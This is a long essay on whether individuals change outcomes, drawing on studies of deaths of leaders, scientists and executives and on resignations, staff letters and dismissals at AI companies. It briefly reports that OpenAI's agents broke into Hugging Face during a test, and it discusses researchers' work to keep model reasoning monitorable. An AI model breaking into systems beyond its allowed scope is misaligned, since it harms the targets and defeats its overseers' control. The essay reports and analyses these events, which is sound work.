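Even a rule that lasts for centuries adds nothing to the inspector's influence if it would have existed without her. The difference a person makes is hard to measure because nobody can run the same decade twice, once with that person and once without. Sudden deaths are the closest we have to such an experiment.

Sudden deaths are better evidence of a person's influence than ordinary departures, which can have the same causes as the changes that follow them. Suppose a farming minister resigns after egg prices double, and her successor relaxes the rules on cages. The successor may be responsible, or the high prices may have caused both the resignation and the new policy. If the minister had died of a heart attack instead, egg prices would probably have had nothing to do with the timing. Some other event that month might still explain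 the new policy, but over dozens of deaths such coincidences should roughly cancel out, and any remaining pattern is probably due to the loss of the people who died.

These studies measure the difference between the person who died and whoever took over, so they test how replaceable that person was. They leave out most of what the person had already achieved. For example, Mao's death in 1976 did not undo the revolution of 1949. But this is the right comparison for someone deciding how much it matters to be alive at a particular time, because their earlier work would also outlast them.

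### National leaders

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Jones and Olken applied this idea to economic growth. Their data covered 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations because an assassin may be reacting to the state of the country. That left 77 deaths from illness or accident, and they could measure the change in growth around 57 of them. Heart disease was the most common cause. Among the accidents, Harold Holt of Australia drowned while skin-diving, and Don Stephen Senanayake of Sri Lanka fell from a horse.

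For each leader's death, the study compared the country's average growth in the five years before and the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth rises and falls anyway, so the study checked whether the changes around deaths were larger than the country's usual ones. The variance of the changes was 31% higher than chance would produce. If leaders made no difference, a result at least this strong would turn up about 6% of the time on the main test and about 2% on a second test that only ranks the changes. When the dates were moved back five years, to when the leader was still alive, the study found nothing unusual. Growth in the previous year did not predict deaths either.

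The extra variance shows roughly how much leaders matter. Let *σ* be the normal year-to-year variation in growth, about 6 percentage points in these countries, and *θ* the effect of having a leader one standard deviation better than average. Chance alone gives the difference between two five-year averages a variance of 2*σ*²/5, and replacing one leader with another, unrelated in quality, adds 2*θ*². The ratio of the total to the chance part is 1 + 5*θ*²/*σ*². Setting this equal to 1.31 gives

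*θ = 6 × √(0.31/5), or about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year*

A country that grew this much faster would be about 16% richer after ten years.

The effect appeared among the 29 autocrats, with an estimate of 2.1 points a year. Chance would produce a result that strong only 2 to 4% of the time. Among the 22 democratic leaders, growth varied no more than usual. The effect was especially clear among the nine autocrats who ruled without political parties and did not appear among the 15 who ruled with them. Jones and Olken think this fits the sociologist Max Weber's view that individual leaders matter most where a bureaucracy or custom does not constrain them.

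These groups are small, and a modest effect could easily go undetected with only 22 deaths. The test also cannot detect a leader's influence when the successor does what the leader would have done. If a prime minister dies and a deputy from the same party carries out the same programme, growth may not change, however much power the office has.

Growth was about as likely to improve after a leader's death as to get worse, and the average change was close to zero. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land and died in a plane crash in 1986. It grew by 2.4% a year afterwards, when his successor introduced free-market policies and made peace with the country's rebels. If Machel's policies were to blame, he had a great deal of counterfactual influence, most of it harmful.

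It is also difficult to tell which leaders mattered. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated how much individual leaders since 1950 contributed to economic growth, and found that few of these contributions were statistically distinguishable from zero. A person could therefore belong to a group that clearly matters even though no one can show that she herself mattered.

### Assassinations

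In *Hit or Miss?* (2007), Jones and Olken later found a way to use assassinations after all. A country where someone shoots at the leader is probably already in trouble, but once the shot is fired, whether the leader dies is largely luck. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded that would probably have killed him. Bad weather had stopped him from flying back to Berlin, so he left early to catch a train.

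*Hit or Miss? The Effect of Assassinations on Institutions and War* covers 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. It focuses on the 251 in which the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb. Before the attacks, the countries whose leaders died were similar to those whose leaders survived in wealth, political system and involvement in war, though they differed in population. After the killing of an autocrat, a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy within a year than after a failed attempt. Over the next 20 years, its changes of leader were also 19 percentage points more likely to follow the legal rules. The difference in democracy remained after ten years but had shrunk considerably after 20. Killing a democratic leader had no detectable effect on either measure.

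The results for war are weaker. Whether the leader lived or died made no detectable difference to the start of new wars. In large wars already under way, a leader's death seemed to lower the chance that the fighting continued by 25 percentage points, but that estimate was only marginally significant and did not hold for the period after 1946. Smaller conflicts tended to intensify after a leader's death. Jones and Olken write that, taken literally, the results suggest the First World War might have begun even if the attempt on Archduke Franz Ferdinand had failed. He is not in their data, because he was an heir to the throne and not a national leader.

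Part of the gap between successful and failed assassination attempts could come from the failures, since a dictator who survives may crack down on his opponents. More speculative comparisons with years when nobody tried to kill the leader suggest that most of the gap comes from the deaths. But about three-quarters of attempts failed, and failure seemed to push countries slightly away from democracy, so attempts did little for democracy on average.

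When autocrats died naturally or by accident, institutions changed much less, and only under the most extreme autocrats. A killing may therefore change a country partly through the shock or through who carried it out, so the 13 points probably overstate the effect of one person's absence.

### Scientists and their fields

Scientists have much less formal power than presidents, so they have to exert influence in other ways. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) used grants, citations, patents and prizes to identify 10,349 elite life scientists, about 5% of the field. Of these, 112 had died at 67 or younger while still doing research, at an average age of 57, after excluding deaths that obituaries suggested colleagues could have seen coming. Those 112 had 5,267 co-authors on the staff of American medical schools. Azoulay and his colleagues matched nearly all of these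 co-authors with similar researchers whose own eminent co-author was still alive.

After the star's death, the co-authors' output fell by 8.2% compared with the matched group, in a count that gave more weight to papers in frequently cited journals. The fall was smaller, but still statistically significant, without the papers written with the star. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and there was no sign of recovery.

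On average, a co-author had last published with the star nine years earlier, and close collaborators did only slightly worse than people who had written one or two papers with the star, so the fall did not come simply from teams losing a member. The stars also did not seem to matter mainly for the favours they could do, since co-authors lost no more when the star had ties to the panels that review applications for federal research grants. The fall was steeper for people who worked on subjects similar to the star's, and for co-authors of the most cited stars. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas that nobody replaced, though they admit they could not test every way in which a star might help friends.

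*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tracked whole fields after a star scientist died, not only the star's co-authors. Collaborators published less in the field, but people who had never worked with the star published markedly more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The working-paper version, which covers 452 deaths, puts the average increase in these outsiders' publications at 8.6%. Many of the new papers came from people who had not been active in the field before. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that stars tend to keep their dominant position "a bit too long".

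So a star can help the people around her and still hold back people she has never met. An estimate of her influence that counted only her co-authors would be too favourable. The inspector could have the same effect if she spent twenty years as the ministry's recognised authority on hens. Her colleagues would rely on her, but a young biologist with a better way of measuring distress might decide that arguing with her was hopeless and work on pigs instead.

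### Founders and chief executives

Companies are a closer comparison for AI than governments or medical schools. *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide, 2013) examined the deaths of more than 500 Norwegian entrepreneurs and found large, lasting effects on their firms. The effects were stronger for founders with more education and experience, but did not differ significantly between small and larger firms. A young firm may depend on its founder for customers and credit as well as decisions, so its losses after the founder's death do not show how much the founder's judgement alone was worth.

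A death also brings in a successor, who may be unusually good or bad. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) avoids this problem by studying Danish chief executives who went into hospital. The same person ran the firm before and after, so the researchers could compare periods with and without the chief executive available. Absences significantly affected profitability and investment. The effects were larger in growing firms, family-controlled firms and industries that depend on skilled staff.

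The researchers found no similar effect when other senior executives went into hospital, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to have influence from just below the top. Someone can cover for a finance director for a few weeks, and if a finance director's absence is hard to detect in the accounts, an analyst's would be harder still. But a finance director who quietly blocked a dishonest deal might have mattered a great deal that year without affecting profits.

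### Discoveries made more than once

The record of invention seems to contradict these studies. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, for example, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection. In the early 1960s the sociologist Robert Merton, working with Elinor Barber, examined 264 such cases in detail. Most had two discoverers, but a few had six or more. If one discoverer had died young, another would apparently still have made the discovery.

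Merton still thought great scientists were important. The physicist Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 of these multiple discoveries, and it took many other scientists, working separately, to find what he had found alone. In Merton's view, a genius does the work of many people, even if others would eventually have done each piece of it.

Lists like these cannot show what share of all discoveries would have been made anyway, because they contain only those that people made at least twice. If a scientist dies before making a discovery that nobody else would have made, no historian will record the loss. The lists also leave out some discoveries that a second person would have made, since researchers often drop a project when they learn that somebody else has finished it.

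Both kinds of evidence can be right, because a person may change when something happens, what form it takes or who controls it without changing whether it happens. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed claims to the telephone at the United States patent office on the same day in 1876. If Bell had died that January, people would probably have had telephones just as soon, but someone else would have held the patent. Wallace had worked out natural selection by 1858. Without Darwin, he might have become the theory's best-known defender, even though he later decided that it could not explain the human mind.

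The studies of deaths mostly measure changes in how soon something happens. An extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year makes a country richer sooner, but its neighbours may reach the same income later. If a star scientist's co-authors publish 8% less after the scientist dies, a treatment may arrive a year late, or another group may find it on time. None of these studies shows that a treatment failed to appear at all.

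Making a change happen sooner can still do a lot of good. If a rule protects 50 million hens a year and the inspector gets it passed three years early, 150 million hens benefit, even if the rule was certain to come. Her effect stops growing once the rule would have existed anyway, unless the early start changed something else, for example by putting sensors into barns before a treaty on AI fixed the standards.

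### Applying this to AI

None of these studies concerns an AI company, but the contrast between autocrats and democratic leaders is probably the closest parallel. A chief executive who controls the board, and whose staff will carry out almost any instruction, resembles an autocrat without a party, so her sudden absence might change a good deal. If the board, investors and regulators limit what she can do, she is more like a prime minister, and her absence might change less. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in 2023, but it chose when to do so, so the removal can't be treated as a chance event.

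Several companies are trying to build much the same technology, so the death of one leading researcher would probably delay it very little. The death could have more effect on which company built it first, or on what goals the first system had. These differences might fade within a few years, much as Bell's advantage eventually faded after his telephone patent expired. Under lock-in they might last, and a delay of a few months at one company could then have a permanent effect.

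The time scale is a more serious problem. Jones and Olken compared five-year averages and left out the year of the death, and the losses among the scientists' co-authors took years to appear. People who expect a short crunch time care most about the weeks when a decision has to be made, and these studies provide almost no evidence about such periods. The hospital study comes closest, because the absences were short. It suggests that a chief executive's absence can quickly hurt a company, but the Danish firms were not making decisions with global consequences.

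Growth, profits and publications are also poor measures of whether someone acted on her values. Suppose an agriculture minister who had banned cages for hens died, and an equally competent successor allowed them again. Hens would be much worse off, but the economy would hardly change, so a study of growth would show no effect. The weak results for democratic leaders therefore don't rule out influence over matters that few people are watching. Jones and Olken measured changes in democracy after assassinations, which is the closest these studies come to an outcome that reflects a leader's values, and found an effect only in autocracies.

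The inspector would not start in any of the posts that these researchers studied. Only a few hundred people are national leaders at any time, and the 112 scientists came from the top 5% of their field. The studies also measure the effect of losing someone others have come to rely on, whereas she would be joining an organisation. A ministry that never hired her would not have arranged its work around her, so it might manage better than if it lost her suddenly in her tenth year. And if she spent those ten years training colleagues to care about hens, her death might change very little, even though she had achieved more than an official whom nobody could replace.

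## What people inside AI companies have been able to change

Most people at an AI company are neither founders nor chief executives, and nobody has measured what happens to a company's AI when one of them dies or falls ill. The evidence about them comes from a few years of news reports and public letters, which are easy to read too much into. Suppose the inspector works for a frontier company and resigns over its plans for barn software. If millions of people read her resignation letter, she has gained attention. If the company then rewrites its rules, its policy has changed, though perhaps for other reasons. The outcome she wanted to change is how much hens suffer, and it changes only if they suffer less as a result.

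### Ten worried people at a careless company

Buck Shlegeris, who works at the research group Redwood Research, argues for staying inside in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagines a rushed company whose leaders talk about AI risk but do little about it. Ten of its staff are seriously worried that its systems will act against people's intentions. They have little influence with management, but many start-ups let people do work they think is useful as long as they do it themselves. The ten can therefore get things done if the company finds it easier to leave them alone than to fire them. Shlegeris thinks they could substantially reduce the danger from that company if they were thoughtful about it. He also expects many more worried people outside the company than inside it, and wants the outsiders to do work that the ten can use.

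His argument is strongest for the first few people. One commenter on the post, who often talks to staff thinking of leaving, usually advises them to stay if their company has very few people working on safety. The commenter makes an exception for Anthropic, where many others would try to do the same things. By this reasoning, the inspector should look for a company where nobody has thought about animals, even if she would like the people better somewhere else.

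Other commenters thought Shlegeris far overestimated what such staff would have to work with. He sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's computing power. If the company has about 1,000 researchers, ten people are 1% of them, and one critic put their share of the computing power at perhaps 0.3%, because the leaders would see little use in their work. He thought they could still do something useful with that much. His main objection was that almost anything useful disturbs other people's work, since even getting information means bothering another team. Someone else pointed out that a company might stop hiring people with these worries, or move its most important project into a small trusted group. A defender of the post conceded that at least some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill.

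Shlegeris was describing a scenario, so we can't tell from his post how often real staff succeed. So far, some have written the rules for an AI, some have resigned, some have organised their colleagues, and some have argued their case from inside until the company dismissed them.

### Writing an AI's character

A few employees have influence because their job is to write the documents that describe how their company's AI should behave, including what it should refuse to do and how far it should question a user's plans. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and one sentence in it could affect millions of conversations.

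In his February 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill called the character of AI systems one of the most important and most neglected influences on how the transition to superintelligence goes. He expects these systems to eventually do most of the world's work, including advising heads of state and running armies, and he thinks many people without strong views about what their AI should recommend will let it guide them. MacAskill agreed with Wiblin that only a few people, even at the leading companies, are deciding what character these systems have. He also thinks that writing today's documents on AI character could be like "writing instructions to god", because they might set a precedent for superintelligence.

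Someone who helps write the document describing an AI's intended character can easily show that she changed policy, because the document is the policy, but it is harder to show that she changed an outcome. Training may not give the AI that character, and a different writer might have written much the same thing. Suppose she adds a sentence telling the AI to mention animal suffering when a farmer asks for help designing a barn, and this spares 30 million hens a year. If there was a two in three chance that whoever would have been hired in her place would have written the sentence, her expected contribution is 10 million hens a year.

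MacAskill wants AI systems to have broad, uncontroversial "prosocial drives" rather than promote a particular moral view. But the less controversial a sentence in an AI's guidelines is, the more likely someone else would have included it. An author therefore makes the most difference with the sentences her colleagues are most likely to remove.

MacAskill's claim is a judgement about the future, and nobody has yet measured how much any one author has mattered. In the comparison of older and newer models described earlier, the companies kept the same ranking. This suggests at most that a company's choices persist, and it can't separate one author's influence from that of the rest of the company. A company could estimate an author's influence better by training two copies of a model, one with a disputed sentence and one without, and comparing the advice they give. But it would still have to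 guess what another author would have written.

### Leaving

People who resign lose whatever influence their job gave them but usually gain more freedom to speak. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left the company in May 2024. The team studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was struggling to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. OpenAI closed the team that week and said it would integrate the team's members more deeply into its other research.

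Leike gained a lot of attention, but the first policy change went against what he wanted. His resignation may not have caused it, since the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, was also leaving, and the team was already short of resources and might not have lasted much longer anyway. Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI, including two who were reportedly fired. That is almost as many as Shlegeris's ten, although OpenAI still had other safety staff.

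Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He said he gave up shares so that he could criticise it. In May, after journalists revealed that departing staff could lose their shares if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise OpenAI, the company released most former employees from these agreements. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign probably helped change the policy, as did the journalists' reporting. The change affected what former staff could say, and only indirectly how OpenAI built AI. Kokotajlo has since worked on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, and may well have influenced more people that way than he could have at OpenAI.

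People who speak out may still be unable to share their evidence. Semafor's *AI workers warn that companies are silencing their concerns* (2024) reported that in June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they accused OpenAI of recklessness but gave few details. The agreements may explain the lack of detail, which left readers with little to check.

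Two more people resigned publicly within a week of each other in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, and Zoë Hitzig announced in a New York Times essay that she was leaving OpenAI, which she thought was repeating Facebook's mistakes. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* said their exits raised new questions about whether commercial pressure was starting to outweigh safety. It is hard to name a policy that either of them changed. In September, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic had largely avoided public rebukes of this kind, which suggests that Sharma's departure drew little lasting attention.

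Nolan was writing about Jacob Coxon, whose resignation had a much larger effect. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Two senior researchers still at Anthropic backed parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. In the same week, the heads of several companies called for slower progress. The Irish Times reported that members of Congress from both parties demanded investigations.

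Coxon's colleagues didn't think he had told them anything new. One wrote that he had taken "the group chat public". But an opinion that many people hold privately can have more effect once they all know the others share it, and Hubinger and Marks may have found it easier to speak because Coxon had gone first.

Coxon was not solely responsible for what followed his resignation. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter about slowing AI down. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that METR's report on the break-in had been a turning point for him. The Journal's account, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, names Tomek Korbak as one of the OpenAI staff who worked with METR on the investigation. If Korbak helped make the report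 more revealing, he may have influenced Coxon's decision to resign.

When a result has a chain of causes like this, people's contributions to it can't simply be added together. If the executives would have spoken out only after the break-in, the report and the resignation had all happened, then Coxon and METR were each necessary. But if someone else would have resigned a week later with the same result, Coxon only made it happen a week sooner.

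The effect on AI development is harder to see. Nolan reported that on 28 August, before Coxon resigned, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Wright (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* that both companies were still training increasingly powerful systems by late November. That month each released new models and Anthropic sold shares to the public. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that Coxon had pledged to donate his own shares. The companies might have moved even faster without him, and some of their pauses during the year were partly a response to pressure from staff. But nobody outside the companies can know how the autumn of 2026 would have gone if Coxon had kept his job.

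### Organising

Coxon also urged other researchers to consider using the moment "to call for different conditions" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A company that can replace one researcher would struggle to replace several hundred at once. The best researchers are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to keep such people.

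In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that he return and the board resign. He was soon back in charge. No other staff letter has had such a clear effect, but this one helped to defeat the board members who had tried to restrain Altman. Leike and Kokotajlo appear not to have signed it. Someone who joins a company to protect animals or prevent a catastrophe may find that most of her colleagues use their power for something else.

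In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*). They wanted the ability to slow AI development if that became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow it yet. This may be why so many senior people could sign, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

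Those signatures make it hard to treat the letter as a case of staff changing their leaders' minds. Amodei didn't need a petition to learn what Anthropic's staff thought, and he could already slow Anthropic's own work without waiting for the government. Still, the letter showed that rivals agreed on something, and it gave the debate the term "pacing". Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed, and that Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at the company, had coined the term. By September executives were using it too.

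In November OpenAI published figures on how well its successive models predict text after the first stage of training. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that it asked other companies to do the same and proposed using the figures to pace development. This is the sort of tool the signers had in mind, although OpenAI's chief scientist was one of them and may have wanted it anyway. Measuring the pace of development is also only a first step towards slowing it.

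Staff claim more direct success in politics. They told Curi they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company ultimately bases its positions on what it sees in its own technology. People close to the companies said executives had also adapted to a political backlash, and now expect some regulation and would rather shape it than simply resist it.

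All three explanations could be true. The cancelled donation is probably the best evidence for staff influence, because the researchers had objected to that particular group. Support for a bill is weaker evidence, since a company that expects to lose a vote has its own reasons to change sides. One person close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, but that may reflect frustration in Washington more than who decides at the company.

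A letter from hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees earlier in 2026 had less success. It urged their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Almost 400 of the first 450 signatures came from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon a few hours after Anthropic's talks broke down. Earlier that week Altman had said that OpenAI, like Anthropic, would refuse to let its models be used in autonomous weapons, but he was already negotiating the deal, according to The Atlantic, as relayed by Hvylya. A letter from nearly 100 OpenAI employees supporting Anthropic's limits did not emerge until hours after he announced the deal, too late to shape it.

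Letters may also have less effect as more are written. The Irish Times reported that some AI workers joked in September that they had lost count of how many they had signed. A lasting organisation could do more, because it can go back to a company that breaks a promise. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is based on this idea. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Coxon resigned, with the aim of helping workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged people who kept their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". The coalition has gained attention, but it is too new to judge by other results.

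Employees acting together will first have to agree on what they want, because a company has much less to fear from a threat to resign if half the staff would stay. Wright cites an Axios report from November, based on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources, which found staff at OpenAI and Anthropic deeply worried about unreleased systems. Some thought all training of new models should stop, while others still believed that people would be able to control AI however powerful it became.

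### The dismissals at OpenAI

Three OpenAI researchers, Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, tried to change the company from inside and lost their jobs. All three wanted to keep AI systems monitorable, meaning that people can check what a system is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. By August 2026 Balesni and some colleagues had written a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that would hide this reasoning. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak, meanwhile, was arguing that METR needed more access for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

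On 1 September the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. While looking for the source of the leak, OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers to unlock their phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

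The two sides disagree about why. Korbak says OpenAI told him that he had dealt with an outside party through unapproved channels. Balesni says the complaint was that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had permission at first, asked the company to remove her access when she no longer needed it, and reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. Korbak, Balesni, Wang and Greenblatt all deny leaking anything.

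OpenAI said the fired researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in their letter, but did not specify it. Balesni said they were fired because they had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

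Outsiders can't tell who is right. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks OpenAI's reasons for the firings looked like pretexts, since it gave each of the three researchers a different one in simultaneous meetings. But one investigation could have found different faults with each of them, and a company worried about leaks might well want to tell them all at once. OpenAI has also said it agrees with the researchers about monitorability. That makes it somewhat less likely that it fired them for holding this view, but it could still have found them inconvenient for pressing it.

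Whichever account is true, the case exposes a weakness in Shlegeris's plan. He assumed that a careful group could make itself easier to tolerate than to fire, and that it would have outside help. Greenblatt was the chief scientist of Shlegeris's organisation, Redwood Research, and had developed many of the ideas in the post with him. At OpenAI, contact with outside helpers became grounds for suspicion. Staff who want such help now have to worry about which conversations could get them fired, and Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns.

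OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies on 8 October. They asked the company to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside it, to stop developments that would make its models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. The dismissals drew lawmakers' attention, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI repeated its commitment to outside assessors and soon announced that it had run a trial with researchers from METR and Redwood. Around the same time, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff much the same access as its own employees, except to the designs of its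 models.

Altman had promised the access on 12 September, almost three weeks before the dismissals, so at most the letter made it more embarrassing for OpenAI to break that promise. The access was also limited, since METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. The researchers cared most about monitorability, which they wrote was already getting worse. Even if future models are easy to monitor, it will be hard to say how much these three people contributed to that.

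### Refusals that nobody hears about

Journalists mostly learn about disputes that the people involved failed to settle quietly. An engineer might persuade her manager to delay a launch by two weeks for another test, which finds a fault that the company then fixes. Or the manager might refuse and she might give up. The public doesn't hear about either case. Most resignations are quiet too. In the discussion of Shlegeris's post, the person who advises staff on leaving said that most people who left because of their company's lack of caution had never directly criticised it. They had found the work very unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere. Another commenter could count only about six people who had spoken out against OpenAI as they left.

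Outsiders can therefore learn very little from the public record about how often objections work. Suppose employees raise 100 serious objections in a year. Managers privately accept 40 and reject 55, and the other five become public disputes, one of which leads to a change. The true success rate is 41%, but outsiders see one success in five, or 20%. If managers instead privately accepted only five and rejected 90, the true rate would be 6%, but outsiders would still see 20%.

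People with inside knowledge often have reasons to slant their accounts. Employees who stay want to believe they are making a difference, and executives prefer to say they had planned a change all along. Wiblin thinks people who pressure AI companies have a "pretty remarkable" record for the modest effort involved, which he attributes partly to the companies' fear of losing staff. He may be right, but he is trying to recruit more people to apply this pressure, and his examples are selective.

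One of those examples also shows how little some insiders know about what their company is doing. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law that, in Wiblin's view, would have made it extremely hard for anyone to stop a company's dangerous work. After the draft leaked and critics attacked it, Anthropic said it would rewrite part of it, though Wiblin thought the most important problem remained. He complained that the secrecy had made it hard even for people inside the company to object. If the inspector took a job at such a company, she might first learn from the newspapers about a decision that affected hens. Before accepting, she could ask former employees what they had managed to stop, although some may have signed agreements that prevent them from answering.

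## What institutions allow any individual to do

Chief executives know far more than their staff about what their companies are doing, but they have less freedom to change it than one might expect from their titles. If the inspector came to run a frontier AI company, she could have its software reject any barn design that gave hens too little room. Egg producers might then switch to a rival's software, investors might press the board to replace her, and a ministry might threaten to cancel its contract. If she proposed to the rival's chief executive that both companies reject such designs, she might be breaking competition law. A leader who wants to slow down AI faces the same pressures, with far more money at stake.

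### Why two worried leaders both speed up

Suppose two companies, A and B, are building the same technology and can each go fast or slow. The market is worth 100 units. If the companies move at the same pace, they get 50 each, but if only one goes fast, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. Each company that goes fast also adds 25 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which each company's leader would count as a loss of 120. So each company that goes fast lowers both leaders' average results by 30. In each pair below, A's result comes first.

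| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slow | 50, 50 | −20, 60 |
| A goes fast | 60, −20 | −10, −10 |

If B goes slow, A's leader gets 60 by going fast and 50 by going slow. If B goes fast, she gets −10 by going fast and −20 by going slow. Going fast is better for her by 10 in both cases, because she gains 40 in the market and loses 30 from the added risk. The same reasoning applies to B's leader, so both go fast and end up with −10, when they could each have had 50 by going slow. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither leader is reckless or doubts that the disaster could happen.

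A leader's values can still make a difference. If A's chief executive counted a disaster as a loss of 200, she would count each company that went fast as a loss of 50, and she would go slow whatever B did. But investors who care only about the market lose 40 when she goes slow. If they can choose the chief executive, they will probably look for someone who worries less about disaster.

A law can change the result by fining companies that go fast. Any fine above 10 is enough if the authorities catch every offender, but it has to be above 50 if they catch only one in five.

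If the companies choose only once, verification doesn't help, because A's leader does better by going fast even when she is certain that B is going slow. It does help if they choose again every month and each promises to go slow for as long as the other does. A company that cheats gains 10 for each month it goes unnoticed. Once its rival finds out, both go fast, and the cheater is 60 a month worse off than under the deal. With a year left, a company gains by cheating only if it can hide it for more than ten months, so inspectors who would notice within a month remove most of the temptation.

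A slowdown is hardest to maintain close to the point of no return, which is when people who talk about crunch time most want one. A company that expects to be decisively ahead within a month has little to fear from its rival's response. If both leading companies knew which month would be the last before that point, each would expect the other to cheat in it, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the month before, or in any earlier one.

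A company with a wide lead can slow down without an agreement. If A is so far ahead that going slow costs it only 20 in the market, A's leader does better by going slow whatever B does. B will still go fast, though, and as it catches up, going slow will cost A more. Once the cost passes 30, A will speed up again.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks competition can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Almost every time, he writes, those companies soon became much more interested in the practice. In the example, any such reward worth more than 10 would make going slow alone the better choice. Amodei concedes that this "Race to the Top" works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On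 Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but thinks the strategy makes rivals race towards superintelligence as well as safety, and that Anthropic's idea of "the top" is far too low.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes how biologists meeting at Asilomar in 1975 did much to keep DNA research from getting ahead of safety, whereas Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max. AI companies are in a position much closer to Boeing's, since the biologists were mostly competing for scientific credit.

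### Investors and competition law

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after it raised $81.3 billion in what UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) calls the largest share offering in history. Its prospectus had warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, the shares rose about 7% that morning. This suggests that investors don't punish all caution, though index funds also had to buy the shares that day, and the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month.

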